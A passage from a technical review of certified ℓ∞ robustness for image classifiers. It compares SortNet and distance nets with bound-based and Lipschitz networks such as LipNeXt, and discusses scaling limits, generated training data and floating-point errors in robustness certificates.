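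If certification had to use little compute, the ranking at 2/255 could change. Linear bounds gave the original MTL-IBP network a certified accuracy of 51.35%, below SortNet's 56.94% and the distance net's 54.12%. But that network's settings were chosen with branch and bound in mind, and a network tuned for linear bounds would probably do better. At 8/255, SortNet leads with either kind of verifier.

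The two approaches differ less in training compute. On CIFAR-10, De Palma's runs took about five hours and SortNet's took nearly 12, each on one graphics card. On 64×64 ImageNet, both took four days, but De Palma's runs used one card and SortNet's used two.

Networks can also be trained without bounds. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, start from an attack-trained network and replace some of its ReLUs with linear functions, choosing those whose wide intervals loosen the next layer's bounds the most. Linear functions need no approximation, so the network becomes easier to verify. On a small four-layer network at 2/255, this took 39 minutes of training and gave 51.6% certified accuracy, compared with 183 minutes and 57.0% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the best version reached only 21.4%, far below IBP and SortNet.

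### What makes the comparison uneven

The most obvious difference is that the leading ordinary networks are convolutional, while SortNet and the distance net are almost entirely fully connected. Convolutions usually help most with clean accuracy, which is where distance-based networks fall furthest behind at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. Part of that gap may therefore come from the architecture rather than from how the networks obtain their certificates. Kaulen and colleagues also tried four other architectures at 2/255, but all were convolutional. The architectural difference makes SortNet's lead at 8/255 more impressive.

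Ordinary networks have also had far more tuning than SortNet. Retuning them with 300 trials per method gained little certified accuracy at 8/255, so more tuning of the same methods is unlikely to close the 4.55-point gap. At small radii, retuning helped some methods a great deal. Nobody has published a comparable search for SortNet, whose settings date from 2022, and it is unclear whether one would bring similar gains.

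The choice of runs matters less, since SortNet's median at 8/255 is still more than four points above AD-CERT's result. The ordinary networks benefit from tuning on the test set, so correcting for this would probably lower their results too.

Extra data would distort the comparison more, so the tables leave out SortNet's result with generated images. Nobody has yet shown how much such images would improve the results of AD-CERT or CC-Dist.

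## What stands in the way of larger certified models

SortNet and the distance net, which still have the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, have about 120 million parameters. Lipschitz networks for Euclidean perturbations have since become much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Distance nets are harder to enlarge because their layers are fully connected, their gradients are sparse, they have done badly with many classes, and graphics cards are built for a different operation.

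### Layers that ignore the image

Each first-layer neuron of a distance net compares its stored vector with the whole image. If the network learns to detect an ear in one corner, it has to learn to detect it again in every other position. A convolution avoids this repetition by applying the same small pattern across the image.

The robustness proof is compatible with convolutions, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues remarked in 2021. A convolutional distance neuron would store a small patch and output the ℓ∞ distance between it and the part of the image at each position. Each output is still an ℓ∞ distance, so the layer stays 1-Lipschitz.

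It is still unknown whether such a network would train well. The larger SortNet that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built in 2022 is a weak test of the idea because its patches cover nearly the whole image. It raised median certified accuracy by just 0.2 points on TinyImageNet and 0.5 points on 64×64 ImageNet. In 2023, Altstidl and colleagues kept the original six layers of 5,120 neurons. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers many convolutional Lipschitz layers, all for Euclidean robustness, but not distance nets.

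Fully connected networks are also hard to enlarge, because doubling the width of every layer quadruples the computation. Altstidl and colleagues gave this as their reason for enlarging only their Euclidean networks. A single large run on CIFAR-10 would still be feasible. A six-layer network with a billion weights would need about 15,400 neurons per hidden layer and about eight times SortNet's computation per image. If training time grew in proportion, SortNet's 12 hours on one graphics card would become four days.

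Larger images are a bigger problem. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the usual size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values. A fully connected first layer with 5,120 neurons would need 771 million weights, more than six times as many as the whole CIFAR-10 network.

### Hardware built for multiplication

An ordinary layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. For a batch of images this is a matrix multiplication, and modern graphics cards have special units for it. A Euclidean distance can use them too, because

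‖x − w‖₂² = ‖x‖₂² − 2 x·w + ‖w‖₂²,

and the middle term is an ordinary product. The ℓ∞ distance has no such expansion. It can be written as

‖x − w‖∞ = maxᵢ max(xᵢ − wᵢ, wᵢ − xᵢ),

which has the pattern of a matrix multiplication, but with subtraction in place of multiplication and a maximum in place of the sum. The special units don't support this.

General-purpose software doesn't help much either. The simplest program would first store every difference between an input and a weight. For a batch of 512 images and a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 neurons, that is 13.4 billion numbers, or 54 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format. The graphics card that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used for their timings has 24 gigabytes of memory, so they wrote their own code to compute the maxima without storing all the differences.

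This disadvantage has mattered little at the sizes tried so far, since an epoch of SortNet on CIFAR-10 takes less time than one of IBP. It should grow as other networks make better use of the hardware. LipNeXt's billion-parameter version trains almost entirely with matrix multiplications in a 16-bit format, and an ImageNet epoch takes 8.9 minutes on eight H100 cards. BRONet, a 2025 Euclidean network with block reflector layers, has only 86 million parameters but takes 10.5 minutes, because its convolutions need complex numbers and can't make full use of low-precision hardware.

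The problem lies more with current hardware than with the operation itself, because a distance neuron needs no multiplications after training. Zhang, Cai and colleagues mention AdderNet, a 2020 design that uses ℓ1 distances to reduce the computation needed for inference but has no robustness guarantee.

### Gradients in wider and deeper networks

Once p is infinite, an epoch trains at most 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights. Widening the layers doesn't raise the number of weights an epoch can train, so in a network with a billion weights the share would be at most 0.06%. A larger distance net therefore depends even more on the training done while p is finite.

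Adding layers makes the finite-p phase worse, because each one multiplies the bound on the Lipschitz constant that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues derived for ℓp-distance neurons. The table compares this bound for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network and a network of the same width with 32 layers, the depth that worked best for LipNeXt.

| p | 6 layers | 32 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 568 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
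| 100 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 1000 | 1.05 | 1.31 |

With 32 layers, a margin that looks sufficient at p = 1000 could be nearly a quarter too small. Lowering the bound to 1.05 would require p to be about 5,400. At that value, a coordinate whose difference is 99.9% of the largest receives less than 0.5% of the largest gradient, compared with 37% at p = 1000. These are worst-case bounds, and the constants measured at p = 8 were well below them, but the bounds suggest that the existing schedule won't work unchanged for much deeper networks.

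### Many classes in a small range

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Each score of a 1-Lipschitz network therefore varies by at most 1 across all possible images. This range probably leaves less room for 1,000 classes than for ten.

The number of classes doesn't limit the margin. The correct class must have the highest score, but all the others can share the same low score. For example, the margins of the distance net that stores its training set depend on how far apart the images of different classes are, and the formula is the same for two classes or 1,000.

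Training with 1,000 classes poses two difficulties. The first is the scale factor s in the cross-entropy loss. At ε = 1/255, a certificate needs a lead of just over 2/255, and s would have to be about 1,400 for cross-entropy to turn that lead over 999 rivals into a probability of 98.3%. With ten classes at 8/255, s = 100 is enough for the same probability. Training can learn a large s, but it starts from 1. The second is that the hinge part of the loss trains only the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival, and a given class is the correct one for only a thousandth of the images, compared with a tenth when there are ten classes.

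This explanation fits the distance net's failure on TinyImageNet, where it struggled even on unperturbed images, but nobody has tested it directly. LipNeXt, whose Euclidean Lipschitz constant is also 1, classifies up to 57.0% of ImageNet correctly, which is evidence against any general barrier.

### How LipNeXt grew

LipNeXt's blocks combine orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, with shifts of the image. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary gradient step makes them non-orthogonal. Most earlier networks calculated an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, which adds computation to every pass.

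LipNeXt updates the matrix X by multiplication instead:

X_new = X · exp(A), with exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Here A comes from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. In two dimensions, the off-diagonal entries of A are −θ and θ, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle θ. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal.

Computing exp(A) exactly is slow. But large networks train with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop after A²/2 if the norm of A is below 0.05 and add more terms otherwise. For θ = 0.03, stopping there stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate, so after every epoch the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Every few steps it also moves halfway back along its recent path, which steadies training.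 Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly a point.

The matrices combine the channels at one position of the image, where a channel is one of the numbers that the network stores per position. To pass information between positions, each block moves a sixteenth of the channels one step in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. Whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. With p as a learned value for each position and S as the shift, a block computes

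Z = σ( M Rᵀ S( R(X + p) ) + b ),

where M and R are orthogonal and σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 in each of 32 blocks give the billion parameters.

Removing the shifts from LipNeXt lowered its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Image structure clearly matters in this test, but the test doesn't measure how much a distance net loses by lacking it. Without shifts, LipNeXt can't relate different positions until its last step, whereas a fully connected layer can.

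Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem. It states that a convolution that treats each channel separately preserves Euclidean distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. The published proof has a gap. It shows that the entries sum to 1 or −1 and their squares sum to 1, then concludes that only one entry is non-zero, but 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also satisfy both conditions. A kernel with these three entries preserves distances on a ring of three pixels. The theorem is true for a kernel of width k if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high. The kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero entries, some shift would make only the first and last of them overlap, and because their product isn't zero, the kernel wouldn't be perpendicular to that copy.

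The table gives results on ImageNet at the Euclidean radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The larger LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 3.6 points higher than the BRONet trained on the same data. It beats the BRONet that was also trained on generated images by only half a point, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. The advantage is clearer at a Euclidean radius of 1, where LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

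Width helped more reliably than depth. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, doubling the width of a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 2,048 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling the width again to 4,096 raised it to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and going to 128 layers added nothing more.

These figures are of little use for judging ℓ∞ robustness, because on images of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255.

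### What could carry over to ℓ∞

Hu and colleagues consider only Euclidean perturbations, so the consequences for ℓ∞ have to be inferred from the definitions.

The orthogonal updates don't work for the ℓ∞ norm because a rotation can make a perturbation larger. For example, rotating (ε, ε) by 45 degrees gives (√2 · ε, 0), which increases the ℓ∞ norm from ε to √2 · ε. The only matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ norm of every vector are those that reorder the coordinates and flip some signs. No continuous path of such matrices connects one to another, so gradient descent can't move between them. A distance net doesn't need these matrices, since its weights are already unconstrained.

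Absolute values and learned position values are safe in every norm, but under the ℓ∞ constraint, a network with absolute values is less expressive than one with MaxMin. The last step, which takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, would also have to change, for instance by taking the maximum instead.

The shifts are the most promising part. They only move values, so they also preserve the ℓ∞ norm. A distance neuron that compares 3 by 3 patches with C channels has 9C inputs. If the network first shifted some channels and then applied distance neurons at each position, each neuron would have only C inputs and still receive information from neighbouring positions. That would cut the computation to a ninth and share weights across the image, but it wouldn't fix the sparse gradients.

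### What generated images add

Larger models need more training data. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. When they added images generated by a diffusion model to the training data, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%, and a network twice as large reached 81.7%.

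The gains for ℓ∞ networks are smaller, but nobody enlarged those networks at the same time. Altstidl and colleagues used images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Each epoch contained 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. At ε = 8/255, training on this mix raised their best result for the plain distance net from 34.25% to 37.53%, and SortNet reached 41.78%.

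SortNet's improvement came from wider margins. Without dropout, its clean accuracy fell by one to two points, while its certified accuracy rose by more than four and certified radii on test images grew considerably. Many images had radii far above 8/255, but the excess doesn't increase certified accuracy at 8/255. Altstidl and colleagues suggest lowering the target for such images.

Increasing the number of generated images from one million to ten million raised the best SortNet's certified accuracy only from 41.76% to 41.78%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, the 3.3 doublings from one to ten million images would have added about 17 points. The most likely explanation is that an image generator trained on 50,000 photographs can't supply as much new information as new photographs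 would. The fixed size of the network may also have limited the gain.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which studies Euclidean networks, proposes that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can concentrate on a robust boundary. It also found that using only generated images led to overfitting and worse results. Altstidl and colleagues, however, found that using only generated images worked better than using only real ones, both for the distance net and for one Euclidean network. These findings are compatible if a mixture of real and generated images works best.

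Altstidl and colleagues recommend larger networks when generated images have removed the overfitting. Increasing the size of their Euclidean networks added about a point. By the estimate above, the same experiment with a billion-weight SortNet would take days rather than months.

### The gap to accuracy under attack

The best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet certifies 40.39% without generated images and 41.78% with them, leaving gaps of 33.3 and 31.9 points.

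Little of this gap comes from weak proofs. The SortNet with 40.39% certified accuracy has 41.50% accuracy under PGD attack, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The rest of the gap comes from differences between the networks themselves, unless stronger attacks lower the 73.71% figure.

Scale probably explains much of the robustness gap between attack-trained networks and SortNet. Brau and colleagues report that the current record for accuracy under attack, about 74%, took 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. If a training step takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, SortNet's 3,000 epochs took roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 20,000 times fewer. Without such scale, AD-CERT's attack-trained teacher was hardly more robust than SortNet.

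A SortNet with 20,000 times the computation would not necessarily reach 74%, because attack-trained networks have a record of improving with scale and ℓ∞ distance nets have almost no such record. Further progress with attack-trained networks also requires more and more computation. A scaling law cited by Brau and colleagues predicts that the robust accuracy of these networks will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations.

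### Certificates and rounding errors

Robustness proofs treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that rounding can make a certificate false. The tests used ReLU networks, Euclidean perturbations and a certifier that was formally verified and computed without rounding.

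For normally trained networks, the false certificates were harmless. Murray found certified inputs whose class changed within the certified radius, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and found no false certificates for any test image at the usual radii.

Someone who controls a network's weights can make the certifier issue false certificates. Murray added a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the small numbers lose their last digits when they are added to the large ones. The network still had 98.33% accuracy and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of these certificates were provably false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

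A larger Lipschitz constant can't account for rounding error, because a rounded computation isn't Lipschitz. For instance, 32-bit numbers near 0.1 are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, but those near 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart. If a neuron adds 10 to its input, the smallest possible change in the input can change the output by more than 100 times as much. Murray therefore keeps the exact Lipschitz constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the certified radius.

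Murray's theorems cover weighted sums but not distance neurons. The following bound applies the same approach to distance nets, but it is an inference rather than a published result.

A distance neuron subtracts, takes absolute values, finds the maximum and adds the bias. Taking absolute values and finding the maximum add no rounding error, since they only drop a sign or select a number. Rounding also never reverses the order of two numbers, so the maximum of the rounded differences is the rounded maximum. The output therefore contains just two rounding errors, one from the subtraction and one from adding the bias, regardless of the number of inputs, whereas a weighted sum of 5,120 products can accumulate thousands.

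In 32-bit arithmetic, one rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose that no distance or output in the network exceeds M in size. Each layer then adds an error of at most about 2uM, and later layers can't enlarge it because they are 1-Lipschitz. After L layers, the error in a score is at most

E ≈ 2LuM.

The error can affect two scores, on both the original and the perturbed image, so a safe certificate requires

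margin > 2ε + 4E.

Setting M = 16 leaves room for the stored values of −10 in layers that start as copies. With six layers, E is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The certified radius shrinks by 2E, or about 0.006/255, so almost no image would lose its certificate. M is also easy to determine, because a perturbation can't change any value inside the network by more than ε, apart from rounding.

Another advantage of distance nets is that their Lipschitz constant is 1 by the triangle inequality, so it does not have to be estimated. Many Lipschitz certifiers estimate each layer's constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping too early makes the certified radius too large.

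An attacker could still choose weights that exploit rounding error. In exact arithmetic, adding a layer that copies its input using stored values and biases of minus one million leaves the network's output unchanged. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the layer rounds its input to multiples of 0.0625, which is almost the entire margin of 0.0627 needed for a certificate at 8/255. The corrected condition would reject such certificates, because M would be a million and the required margin would be far larger than any the network could have.

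The same calculation limits how much a distance net could save by using less precise numbers. LipNeXt uses the 16-bit format bfloat16, for which u is 2⁻⁸. With six layers and M = 16, E would then be 0.75 and the required margin would exceed 3. Scores that each vary by at most 1 are unlikely to produce a margin close to that. Float16, a more precise 16-bit format with u = 2⁻¹¹, would still require a margin of 0.44 instead of 0.063. These are worst-case figures, and smaller stored values would reduce them, but a distance net in 16-bit arithmetic would need a much more careful proof.
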